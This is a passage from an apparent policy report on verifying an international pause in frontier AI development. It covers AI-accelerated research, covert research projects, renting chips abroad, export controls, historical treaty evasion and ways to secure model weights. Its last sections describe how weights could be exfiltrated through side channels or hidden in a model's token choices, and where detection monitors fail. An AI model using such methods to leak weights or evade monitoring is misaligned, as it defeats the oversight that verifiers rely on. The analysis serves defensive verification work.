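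These estimates are compatible because AI doesn't speed up all of the work. If AI makes 60 percent of a project four times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the project takes 0.6/4 + 0.4 = 0.55 of its original time, so it runs about 1.8 times as fast. On the August estimate, a group that gave up AI entirely would have kept more than half its speed.

The penalty for moving research to people and small offline machines is probably growing. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated closely with people on more than 90 percent of the work, but ran none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic compiled these figures from internal records such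 as Slack messages. It acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI is also trying to automate research and gave an update in early September. In November, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so the public can't check the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

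An offline group would also get less out of its chips if it couldn't use a leading AI model to speed up its code. Anthropic regularly gives its models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make it run faster. In April its best model averaged a 52-fold speedup, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Code that experts had already tuned would leave less room for improvement, but any remaining gain would matter a lot to a group with only 16 chips.

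### Open-weight models on a few machines

The group could recover some of this speed with an open-weight model, whose published weights anyone can download and run. It works without a network connection, and its developer can't see what users do with it. At one byte per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters fits on two H100s.

Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. In March 2026 the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 3.3 percent, up from 0.5 percent in August 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In the Arena ranking, where people vote on which of two answers is better, Anthropic scored 1,503 and DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, scored 1,424. By the standard rating formula, that 79-point gap means voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 61 percent of the time. But a vote on a single answer is weak evidence of whether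 a model can carry out research for hours.

The time lag may matter more. Scher suggests that what outsiders can learn from the open-source community is perhaps several months behind the frontier. If open-weight models were six months behind, an offline group in August 2026 would have had roughly the AI help that Anthropic had in February, when Claude led less than 1 percent of the work. That share also depends on how willing staff were to delegate. An agreement that stopped new training would keep better models from appearing, but nobody could recall the models people had already downloaded.

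### How many people matter

A verifier who can't see the machines might still watch the researchers, because few people can do frontier research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They counted 2,708 credited contributors across six models, including 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, then raised the figure to allow for Anthropic, xAI and other companies that don't publish enough detail to count.

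Scher and colleagues consider tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of people relevant to frontier AI development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. A much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development, though the evidence for this is thin. Scher and colleagues cite a 2025 interview in which David Luan, who ran Amazon's AGI research lab, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget.

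Whether it is practical to watch individual researchers depends on how many there are. If one official could keep track of 20 people (an invented ratio), 500 researchers would take 25 officials, 5,000 would take 250, and 70,000 would take 3,500. Recruitment is also easier to notice in a small group. The absence of 20 people from a large conference would attract no attention, but a covert project that hired 20 of the top 500 researchers would take 4 percent of them, and their former colleagues would probably wonder where they had gone.

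The draft treaty would therefore have governments monitor where former AI researchers work. Giving them other work could also help. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, employed Soviet nuclear researchers on peaceful projects so they had less reason to sell their skills. But a list of known researchers would gradually go out of date, and a patient state could train new ones who were never on it.

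Automation would make the list less useful much sooner. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

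A covert project using such agents could manage with far fewer experts, though it would still need someone with good judgment about which problems to pursue. The need for human judgment may also be shrinking. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice and asked its models what they would have done next. An AI judge preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Because Anthropic deliberately selected poor human choices, the rise is better evidence than either figure alone.

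Scher sees one advantage for the verifier in this change, because intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Mint reported that Anthropic runs about 30,000 research and engineering agents at a time, and that an automated monitor already checks each of their actions before it takes effect. No employer could check its staff's conversations this way. But the advantage disappears when the agents run on an offline machine.

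### Watching researchers at work

As long as people do much of the research, the verifier can check their workplaces. Scher's proposals for this apply to declared organizations, so they would constrain a company like OpenAI much more than a secret military laboratory.

The most direct way to catch this is to place full-time auditors inside the organization. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, normally two at each. At an AI developer, an auditor could ask why a team had stopped writing things down, or how it had reached a finished method with no failed attempts on record. But staff could avoid the auditor by meeting elsewhere, since research discussions, unlike reactors, can be moved off site.

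Companies would worry about their secrets, especially since the draft treaty would have the United States and China supply the auditors. One answer is to give auditors broad access but limit what they can report. METR's work at Anthropic is a small example. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence behind them. A rival government may not accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence unless it trusts the auditor completely.

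Anthropic is also trying a voluntary form of resident auditing. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture will work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. They will test models and check safety commitments rather than look for banned research. No standards exist yet for what they may see or how they should report it. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and more than 100 researchers have signed a letter asking for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent", as AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported. An international verifier would have to employ its own auditors to avoid this conflict of interest.

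Monitoring software on work devices could cover far more activity than an auditor can. Companies and government agencies already use software that records what staff do and blocks them from copying sensitive files, but oversight by outside inspectors would be new. A researcher could avoid the software by using a personal laptop. The software would also record private messages, so Scher suggests automated analysis to protect privacy, which might let inspectors see only flagged activity. This still requires trust in whoever controls the software, and Scher warns that governments could misuse such tools for political repression.

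An agreement could require the highest-risk researchers to work in secured rooms, like those where American officials read classified documents, to stop them from switching to personal devices. They would leave their phones outside, and inspectors could check door records and network activity, as some employers do to find staff who secretly hold a second job. The researchers could still think at home and remember what they had worked out. The rooms would be a heavy burden on people who may have done nothing wrong, and some would quit. Limiting the requirement to the few hundred most critical researchers would affect fewer people, and good pay might keep them from leaving.

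The remaining checks create records that off-log work would contradict. Researchers could have to register their plans before starting, as they already do for clinical trials and studies on human subjects. A party doing secret research would not register it, but skipping registration would itself be a clear violation, which is easier to prove than the purpose of an experiment. Registration would expose unpublished ideas to the verifier, and it is hard to predict where research will lead. Automated screening could limit the exposure and avoid the long delays of medical reviews, but it would not make research easier to predict.

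Rules could also require organizations to keep meeting notes, code changes and computing records, and to hand over selected ones on request. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors similar access to facility records. Sharing selected records exposes less than hosting a resident auditor would, but Scher considers it weaker evidence, since a party can leave its secret work out of the notes. He suggests a signed ledger of the organization's code to make later rewriting harder. Inspectors could then look for a large block of finished code with no earlier versions and no matching AI session. At a company where AI writes most of the code, such a block would justify a question, though people still write some code themselves.

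Signed statements are the cheapest check. Scher proposes that at least five employees from different divisions periodically declare that no restricted research is under way or planned. The proposal is modeled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law under which chief executives certify their companies' accounts and face criminal penalties for lying. Signing reveals little private information, but managers could choose signers who know nothing about a secret project, so the verifier could pick them at random instead. If 20 of 1,000 employees knew about a secret project, five random signers would include at least one of them about 10 percent of the time, and four such draws in a year would do so about 33 percent of the time. That employee would have to lie in writing, refuse to sign or tell the truth. Scher expects such statements to be ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

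### Twenty researchers with sixteen chips

A state could have 20 researchers work for a year in a building with 16 H100s and no network connection. The draft treaty would allow the chips without monitoring, and they would use about 16 kilowatts, which an ordinary office can supply. Neither the purchase nor the power use would attract attention.

Over the year, the chips could perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Scher estimates that about half of Barnett's innovations each took less than roughly 10^21 FLOP in total. If failed attempts used ten times as much computing as successful ones, the group's chips could support about 18 innovations that took 10^21 FLOP each, or about two that took 10^22. The group might produce fewer, since 20 people might not have 18 good ideas in a year.

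The group would have to split its chips between AI help and experiments, and a better assistant would leave fewer for experiments. By the estimate used earlier for AI researchers, two H100s could run about 20 agents, one for each person, on a model with 100 billion parameters. That would leave 14 chips for experiments. A model with a trillion parameters would need at least 13 chips for its weights alone, leaving at most three for experiments, about four fifths fewer than with the smaller model.

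The people would be easier to notice than the machines. If they left leading companies to join the project, the verifier would have 20 departures to explain. They could keep their jobs and work on the project in the evenings, but at ten hours a week they would do the work of only about five full-time researchers. They would also have to hide the project from auditors and colleagues. A state could avoid these problems by using people from its own military laboratories, where the verifier might have no auditors. The best chance of finding the project would then be an interview or an informant.

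At the end of the year, the group might have several methods that work on small models. It could test one in a run of 10^23 FLOP, but that would take all 16 chips for six months. A much larger run would need a bigger hidden site or a declared one, where inspectors could examine the code.

If AI systems could do all of the research, the state would not need the 20 people. The same chips could run the 80 AI researchers estimated earlier, with a technician or two to keep the machines working. The verifier would have no missing experts to notice, and nobody on the project would need to work at a declared company.

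## Research moved abroad or to contractors

A small office with 16 chips can work without outside help. A party that wants a thousand chips but does not want to hide them at home could rent them abroad, hire a company the verifier is not watching, or move the project to a state that never joined the agreement. All of these options involve outsiders, such as a landlord, a supplier or a foreign government, and dealings with them leave records.

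### Renting chips in another country

The best evidence on renting comes from American export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but until November 2026 Chinese companies could generally rent the same chips in data centers abroad.

In March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of data for training an AI model, according to *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025). Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center and planned to bring the finished model home. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be about 2,400 chips.

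The company first used a subsidiary registered in Singapore. When this drew scrutiny, it switched to a Malaysian company with Malaysian directors to attract less attention, according to MSPoweruser's *Chinese AI Firms Fly Hard Drives, Tap Foreign Nvidia Servers*. Even so, the project must have left a rental contract, a company registration, payments and flight bookings. The data center's operator could see which company paid and how much power the servers drew, but not necessarily who was behind the company. The Malaysian government seems to have learned of the project from the press. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025) reported that the government was checking the story six days after it was published.

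A research project could leave fewer traces if its staff logged in from home, used public data and sent back only code and results. Transferring even 80 terabytes would take about a week over a steady connection of one gigabit per second. The main trace would then be the rental itself.

Some large rentals have become public. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, signed a $150 million contract for Nvidia's B300 chips in an Indonesian data center. It agreed to pay about 50 percent in advance, compared with the typical 15 percent, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). A bank might notice an advance of $75 million when it expected about $22 million. Two people with direct knowledge of this deal told a reporter about it.

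Official filings can also reveal a rental. According to documents filed with regulators in Beijing, Moonshot rented 32 servers with B300 chips in August 2026 (The Standard, *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*). Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Nobody knows how many rentals reporters and regulators missed, so these cases can't show how often a verifier would catch one.

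### American law on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, used to advise that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the seller ships nothing to the user. It changed course with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a license if they know that their chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives certain companies access to a large amount of computing power. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

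The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed that accounts for arithmetic precision. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The medium project would exceed the limit by a third, while the small project would use about 2 percent of it. Computing power in linked data centers counts together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "linked" means networked so that the sites share work and data as one system. A research project could therefore rent 500 H100s at each of two unconnected sites and run separate experiments without reaching the limit at either.

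The rule also applies to chips already abroad. An operator that starts providing this much computing power to a restricted company needs its own license, and one already doing so has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that the rule also covers remote access used to train models for restricted companies, so hiring a foreign firm to do the training would not avoid it.

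Moonshot dropped its Indonesian deal the week the rule came out. This suggests the rule can deter a company that rents openly and has a large sum at stake, but a covert project would be harder to deter.

The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says it appears to expand BIS's authority. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. BIS now claims that its rules have prohibited such rentals since 2023, which The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats as a surprise to the industry.

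Congress could settle the question. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but the Senate had not voted on it by July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in December that congressional leaders had agreed to add the AI Overwatch Act, which also has remote-access provisions, to the annual defense bill. Congress had not yet passed the package.

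An international agreement could not adopt the American rule unchanged, because the rule is meant to slow China and its allies. A verifier would also need to know what American companies rent abroad.

### Checking who the customer is

Banks must establish who their customers are, and an agreement could require the same of companies that rent out chips. The American rule does this indirectly, through chip sellers. BIS expects them to keep records of how a foreign data center checks its customers and who owns those customers. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the seller must resolve the problem before shipping, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

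Only two of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared require computing providers to check their customers. MIRI's draft treaty also leaves these checks out, but they matter less there because inspectors would monitor every large cluster regardless of who rented it. The checks would matter more for a cluster rented in a country that the inspectors could not enter.

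A company's legal owner may not be the person who controls it. The Malaysian company with Malaysian directors would probably have passed a basic check, since its registration need not have shown any link to China. A stricter check would cover who provided the money and who logged in. Staff can hide their location by connecting through a computer in a third country, but the source of the money is harder to hide, because a new company has no income to explain spending millions of dollars on chips.

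A company that rents out computing power may also not want to know what its customers are doing. McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer, so Nvidia profited from its purchases. Voluntary reporting would do little about a provider that doesn't want to know. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes a proposed Cloud Security Act that would let cloud providers report suspicious customers to the government but not require them to.

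Before the November rule, Nvidia said it would stop selling to buyers that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. Under that generous limit, a buyer with 10,000 chips could still have rented 5,000 to them, enough for five medium projects. Nvidia has since announced that cloud companies outside the United States must install software that can track where their chips are. The software could show that a chip was still in Malaysia, but not who was using it.

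A party could also split its rentals among several customers, as it could split a training run. If checks began at 16 H100s, the medium project would need 67 customers with 15 chips each. The verifier could still link the customers through a shared bank account, matching code or logins by the same people, but only if the companies renting out the chips kept records of these and handed them over.

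### Subsidiaries and contractors

Resident auditors, registered research plans and signed statements apply only to declared organizations. A developer could avoid them by giving the work to an undeclared subsidiary, a university group or a contractor. It could also divide the work among several firms so that none of them knew the purpose of the whole project.

Moving research abroad or to contractors would leave ordinary business records, such as contracts, invoices, payroll and shared code. Tax officials and accountants might see the payments but would have no reason to ask about an algorithm. Auditors at the declared developer would have a better chance of catching the move, because they could ask what the company got for its payments. If the company spent $20 million on "data services" and had no data to show for it, the auditors could visit the supplier. They could also look for staff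 who left for a small, unknown firm and stayed in daily contact with their old team.

A developer has less control over contractors. Their employees have less reason to be loyal to it, and an unpaid contractor has a reason to complain. But an employee who knows only one part of the project may have nothing to report. The network run by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan took advantage of this on a large scale.

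### The Khan network

In the early 1970s Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company. He took home designs for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and used them in Pakistan's nuclear weapons program. From the late 1980s his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, and later to North Korea and Libya.

Libya's order, for 10,000 centrifuges, was the most ambitious, and the network spread the manufacturing over several countries. B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman based in Dubai, placed an order worth about $3 million with Scomi Precision Engineering in Malaysia, where a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, supervised production. Scomi later said it had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Workshops in Turkey supplied motors and electrical equipment, and a South African firm built the pipework for handling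 uranium gas. Trading companies in Dubai received goods and sent them on under false descriptions.

The Malaysian workshop only had to make centrifuge parts. Libya and Malaysia had both joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the treaty's inspectors mainly checked nuclear material and declared nuclear sites, so their checks did not normally cover a machine shop outside Kuala Lumpur.

Informants and intercepted cargo, rather than inspections of the workshops, exposed the network. American and British intelligence had watched it for years and had sources inside it, reportedly including members of the Tinner family. In October 2003 German and Italian authorities helped divert a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, to the Italian port of Taranto while it was on its way from Dubai to Libya. Searchers found centrifuge parts from the Malaysian workshop in five containers. Libya had already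 begun secret talks with Britain and the United States. It renounced its weapons programs in December and then gave inspectors documents and equipment that revealed much of the network. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

Every order had produced invoices and shipping papers, but these looked harmless until investigators knew which companies to examine. A verifier of AI research would have the same difficulty and less chance of intercepting a delivery, because contractors can send code and results over a network, whereas centrifuge parts had to reach Libya by ship or plane. The verifier would probably depend even more on informants and on tracing payments back to the party.

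### Making states answer for their companies

An agreement could hold each party responsible for what its citizens and companies do abroad. The Chemical Weapons Convention does part of this by requiring member states to apply their criminal law to their own nationals anywhere. After the Khan affair, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to control exports of weapons technology and to forbid private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

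Such laws work against people who act without their government's approval, but work poorly when the government is involved or would be embarrassed by a trial. Pakistan's president pardoned Khan the day after he confessed, and Pakistan refused to let foreign investigators question him. Pakistan had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but a member state with a covert project would be just as reluctant to prosecute the people running it.

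The agreement could instead treat restricted research by a party's company abroad as the party's own violation, whether or not the government had ordered it. The verifier would then still have to prove who owned the company, but not who gave the order. States would resist taking the blame for a business they could not monitor. They might accept a milder rule under which a party avoids blame if it closes the project, opens the records and lets inspectors interview the staff.

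Independent contractors are harder to cover because they may have no owner or employee from the party. The American rule partly addresses this because its coverage also depends on who receives the trained model. Coverage under an agreement could depend on who paid for the research and who received the results.

### Hosts outside the agreement

A party could also move the whole project to a state that had not joined. That state's government would see almost everything, including imported chips, electricity use and visas for foreign researchers. But it would owe the verifier no information, and inspectors would have no right to enter. The verifier would have to rely on satellites, spies and records from elsewhere, such as chip sales and flights. If the researchers worked remotely, there would be no flight records either.

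Germany moved banned military work to the Soviet Union after the First World War. The Treaty of Versailles (1919) banned Germany from having military aircraft, tanks or poison gas, and Allied inspectors checked its factories and barracks. They could not inspect the Soviet Union, which was not a party to the treaty. The German army wanted somewhere to train and test weapons, and the Soviet government wanted German money and technology.

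From 1925 the German army ran a secret flying school at Lipetsk, southeast of Moscow, where it trained about 120 fighter pilots and tested new aircraft. In 1926 Germany and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a tank school near Kazan, code-named Kama, which began teaching in 1929. German and Soviet officers trained there together, and the Germans tested prototype tanks that their manufacturers called "tractors". At a third site, Tomka, the two countries tested poison gas. German pilots left the army on paper and traveled to Russia as civilians. They brought back mostly skill and test results, which inspectors in Germany could not find by searching a factory.

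A dispute with a contractor helped expose the arrangement. The aircraft maker Junkers had built a factory near Moscow with the German army's backing, lost money on it, and set out its grievances in a memorandum that reached members of the German parliament. On 3 December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* reported on the factory and on shipments of Soviet-made shells to Germany. Two weeks later Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, told parliament about the secret dealings, and the government fell the next day.

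The work continued after the exposure. Nine days after the newspaper report, the Allies agreed to withdraw their inspectors from Germany because they wanted better relations with it. Lipetsk stayed open, and Kama's first course began more than two years after the scandal. In 1929 the magazine *Die Weltbühne* published an article hinting that German military aircraft were abroad. In 1931 a German court sentenced both the article's author and the magazine's editor, Carl von Ossietzky, to 18 months in prison for it. The schools closed in 1933, when German-Soviet relations broke down after Hitler came to power.

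The German government could not keep the secret, but the Allies did not act on what they learned. A verifier that discovered an AI project in a non-party state would need a planned response and evidence strong enough to convince governments that might prefer to ignore it.

### Withholding chips and putting pressure on hosts

MIRI's researchers compare the problem of states outside their draft treaty to that of preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The coalition behind the treaty would crack down on chip smuggling and try to keep chips away from anyone who refused monitoring. MIRI's researchers also expect social pressure and government action to discourage most leading researchers from defecting. One critic suggested that drug cartels could buy up chips that the agreement had made useless. A MIRI researcher replied that monitored chips could still run existing models, so their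 owners would have a legal use for them.

Koopmanschap and Barten found limits on chip exports in three of the eight proposals they compared. The draft treaty is the only one that would also limit non-parties' access to cloud computing. Without that limit, a state that could not buy chips could rent them from a party's data centers.

The American rule, one example of how export limits might work, requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if the seller meets reporting requirements. But no export limit can remove chips already in a country. If a non-party had 100,000 H100s when the agreement began and lost 10 percent of its remaining chips each year (an invented rate), it would still have about 59,000 after five years, enough for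 59 medium projects. If another producer stayed outside the agreement, a non-party could also buy from it.

Pressure on host governments is meant to deal with what export limits miss. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of its rule, and it may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or trade bans on the companies involved. Pressure can also lead a host to provide information. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. An inspector could compare the two figures to look for unreported chips, but the small project would again draw too little power to stand out.

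Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions, then disrupt the project if these failed, with force as a last resort. Their approach depends on knowing where the project is and being willing to accept the consequences of stopping it. A poor country that depends on the coalition for trade might give in quickly. A nuclear-armed state, or one whose help the coalition needed for something else, could probably hold out much longer. Pakistan faced few penalties over the Khan network, partly because the United States needed its help in Afghanistan.

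Threats could also drive a host closer to the party that wants to use it. The coalition could instead offer chips and access to existing models to states that accept inspections. This would give a government with a growing data center industry a reason to join. But it would also put more chips in more countries, and the verifier would have to be able to inspect all of those chips.

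## Keeping track of declared model weights

Hidden chips are much more useful to a covert project that has a capable research model to run on them. A verifier that can't find the chips might therefore try to keep the model's weights away from them. The trillion-parameter model that would barely fit on the small project's 16 chips takes up about 1 terabyte (TB).

### Why counting copies doesn't work

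Nuclear inspectors add up the uranium that entered a plant, subtract what left, and compare the result with the amount they find there. If someone has taken 25 kilograms, the plant is 25 kilograms short. When the figures are ambiguous, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can measure the whole stock again, which is slow and costly but can settle whether any uranium is missing.

Copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inspector who arrived the day after a theft would still find every declared copy where it should be, with the right hash. Baker and colleagues explain that the IAEA checks separately whether a state's declaration is correct and whether it is complete. Inspecting declared weights can show that the declaration is correct, but it gives no evidence that the declaration is complete.

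The size of the weights helps the verifier. IAPS points out that nobody can memorize a terabyte or pass it on in conversation, as a researcher could with an algorithm. The weights have to leave through the main network, the separate network that administrators use to manage the machines, some covert channel, or a storage device that someone carries out. The verifier can therefore try to guard these routes.

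### Copies made before the agreement

Guarding the exits does not address copies that are already outside. By the time an agreement takes effect, a developer may have its best model on servers in several data centers and in backups. Foreign spies may have it too, since Scher doubts that company security would withstand a well-resourced state. A party could delete copies while inspectors watched, but the inspectors still wouldn't know whether others existed. Old transfer records and interviews with the staff who handled backups might reveal an undeclared copy, but they could not show that there were none.

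Scher and Thiergart propose confining a model to the data center where it was trained and perhaps a few others. They want work on security to start early, because security good enough to stop the most capable states could take many years to build. It would also have to work against the country where the data center is located.

A halt in AI development would make old copies of model weights more valuable. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) suggests that a theft lasting months or years may not matter much, because the model could be out of date before the thief has all of it. But if an agreement stopped new training, the best model on the day it took effect would remain the best. A cautious verifier should assume that a covert project has every model its country's developers had before that day. Custody is more useful for models trained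 later, if the agreement allows any.

### Encrypting weights for particular chips

A verifier could require developers to encrypt stored weights so that only attested chips can decrypt them. Whoever held the decryption key would check a chip's attestation before giving it the key. To constrain the data center's owner, the verifier would have to hold the key or share control of it.

Nvidia's recent chips can already do much of this. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a Blackwell chip releases the keys for a protected session only after its attestation passes verification, and it encrypts the data it exchanges with other chips. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that encrypting the link between processor and AI chip slows a model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7 percent, and larger models hardly at all.

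This defends well against a thief who has broken into the data center's software, but much less well against an owner with physical access to the chips. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* says these protections were built to resist attacks by other software, not physical tampering. Sources also disagree about what the protections cover. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes chips such as the H100 as encrypting data in memory. *CloakLM* (2026) says that on this generation of chips and the next, the weights sit unencrypted in the AI chip's memory, where access controls limit which programs can read them. Decrypting the weights each time the model used them would be too slow.

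Hardware tampering is also harder to catch when tracking weights than in logging, because a single altered chip could leak the decryption key and expose the whole model. To have a 95 percent chance of finding one altered chip among 10,000, inspectors would have to test 9,500.

Encryption also doesn't help if the party ever had the weights in readable form, as every developer of an existing model has. In principle, a developer could avoid this by training a new model inside the protected environment from the start. Scher and Thiergart mention the more speculative option of running a small part of the model only in a monitored data center, so that nobody could use the rest without it. This would work only if that part were very hard to reproduce.

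### Limiting what leaves the site

An office connection commonly runs at 1 gigabit per second, which is enough to send 1 TB out of a building in about 2.2 hours. The verifier could cap the connection's speed, but the site still has to send answers to its users. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, each with enough outside bandwidth for text but too little to take part in a larger training run.

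By the earlier estimate of 500 tokens a second per H100, such a group would produce 64,000 tokens a second. At about four bytes per token, sending this output takes 2 megabits per second. If the connection carried only weights, someone could copy the model out in about 45 days. A bandwidth cap gives inspectors time, but they also need to check what the traffic contains.

They would also have to consider routes other than the network cable. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) considers the case where the data center's owner is the violator and may have hidden transmitters inside the servers. It collects laboratory results on how fast data can travel by radio, sound, power lines and cooling water.

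| Route | Speed | Time to move 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Network connection | 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours |
| Ultrasound through 6 cm of steel | 17 Mbit/s | 5 days |
| Radio signals from memory chips, through a concrete wall | 100 kbit/s | 2.5 years |
| Leakage at 5 kbit/s, a level MIRI would tolerate | 5 kbit/s | 51 years |

MIRI proposes making every covert route so slow that it is hardly worth using. Metal enclosures would weaken signals, jammers would mask them, and sensors would detect any that remained. Inspectors would arrive unannounced to look for hidden devices. MIRI calculates that even a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years to smuggle out at 5 kilobits per second. The limit would have to apply to the whole site, though, because 100 enclosures each leaking a different part of a model at that speed could together leak 1 TB in about six months.

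The materials would cost an estimated 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the price of the servers they protect. That estimate excludes guards and inspections, and taking apart ten server racks could destroy $40 million of hardware. The design came from three weeks of research. MIRI recommends that potential parties build a prototype and try to defeat it before relying on the design.

Someone could get around all of these limits by carrying a drive out by hand. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold 1 TB, and the four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia had 80 TB in their suitcases. Unlike uranium, a memory card gives off no radiation that a detector at the gate could pick up. The verifier would need its own guards and cameras, searches at the doors, locks on the ports where someone could attach a drive, and a rule that discarded drives never leave intact.

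MIRI is optimistic partly because a party that wants to stay covert loses if inspectors catch it even once. This argument is strong for secret computing work, which has to keep sending data in and out, but weaker for weights, because the party needs to get a copy out only once and can then use it indefinitely.

### Data hidden in a model's answers

Someone who controls the servers could also hide the weights in the model's ordinary answers. A language model usually has several reasonable choices for the next token, and a choice between two of them can stand for a 0 or a 1. An accomplice posing as a customer would collect the answers and reassemble the weights from these bits.

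Rinberg and colleagues designed a check for this. A model picks each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the log records the seed, a separate server can work out which token the model should have picked at each point and compare it with the one the user received. This takes much less computing power than generating the answer, because the server can check all the tokens in one pass. The server needs to check only a random sample of answers.

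As with rerun jobs, rounding causes some mismatches even on honest servers. In these experiments, it left more than one acceptable token at only about 2 percent of positions. If each of those positions had two acceptable tokens, a thief could hide about one bit in every 50 tokens without standing out.

In tests on Qwen3-30B, a Chinese open-weight model, the check cut the information that could leak by more than 99.5 percent. Stealing a 1 TB model from a service that sends out about 1 TB of text a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The false alarm rate is unclear, because the paper's abstract gives it as below 1 percent and its introduction as 0.01 percent. Even the lower rate would produce about ten false flags in 250 answers of 400 tokens each.

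Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) ran into this problem in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, when they set an alarm to go off at the first token that the earlier method classed as dangerous. The alarm went off in nearly every set of 250 honest answers. It also missed every leak by an attacker who didn't know the seed, because that attacker used only likely tokens. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine evidence from many tokens, so this tested one way to use their method.

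Ortega-Fernandez and her coauthors instead add up evidence across answers. Their alarm has at most a 1 percent chance of ever going off falsely, however long it runs, if honest traffic stays like the traffic used to set it. It caught attackers who didn't know the seed after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model. Attackers who knew the seed could choose tokens that looked more like rounding errors. On Qwen3-30B, one such leak of 0.03 bits per token went undetected for all 250 answers.

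At that rate, 1,000 H100s would need about 17 years to leak 1 TB, but 100,000 would need two months if the thief could collect every answer. A monitor that ran longer might catch the leak. The verifier could also reduce the rounding differences that hide it. Baker and colleagues suggest running models with whole-number arithmetic, which gives the same result whatever order the numbers are added in.

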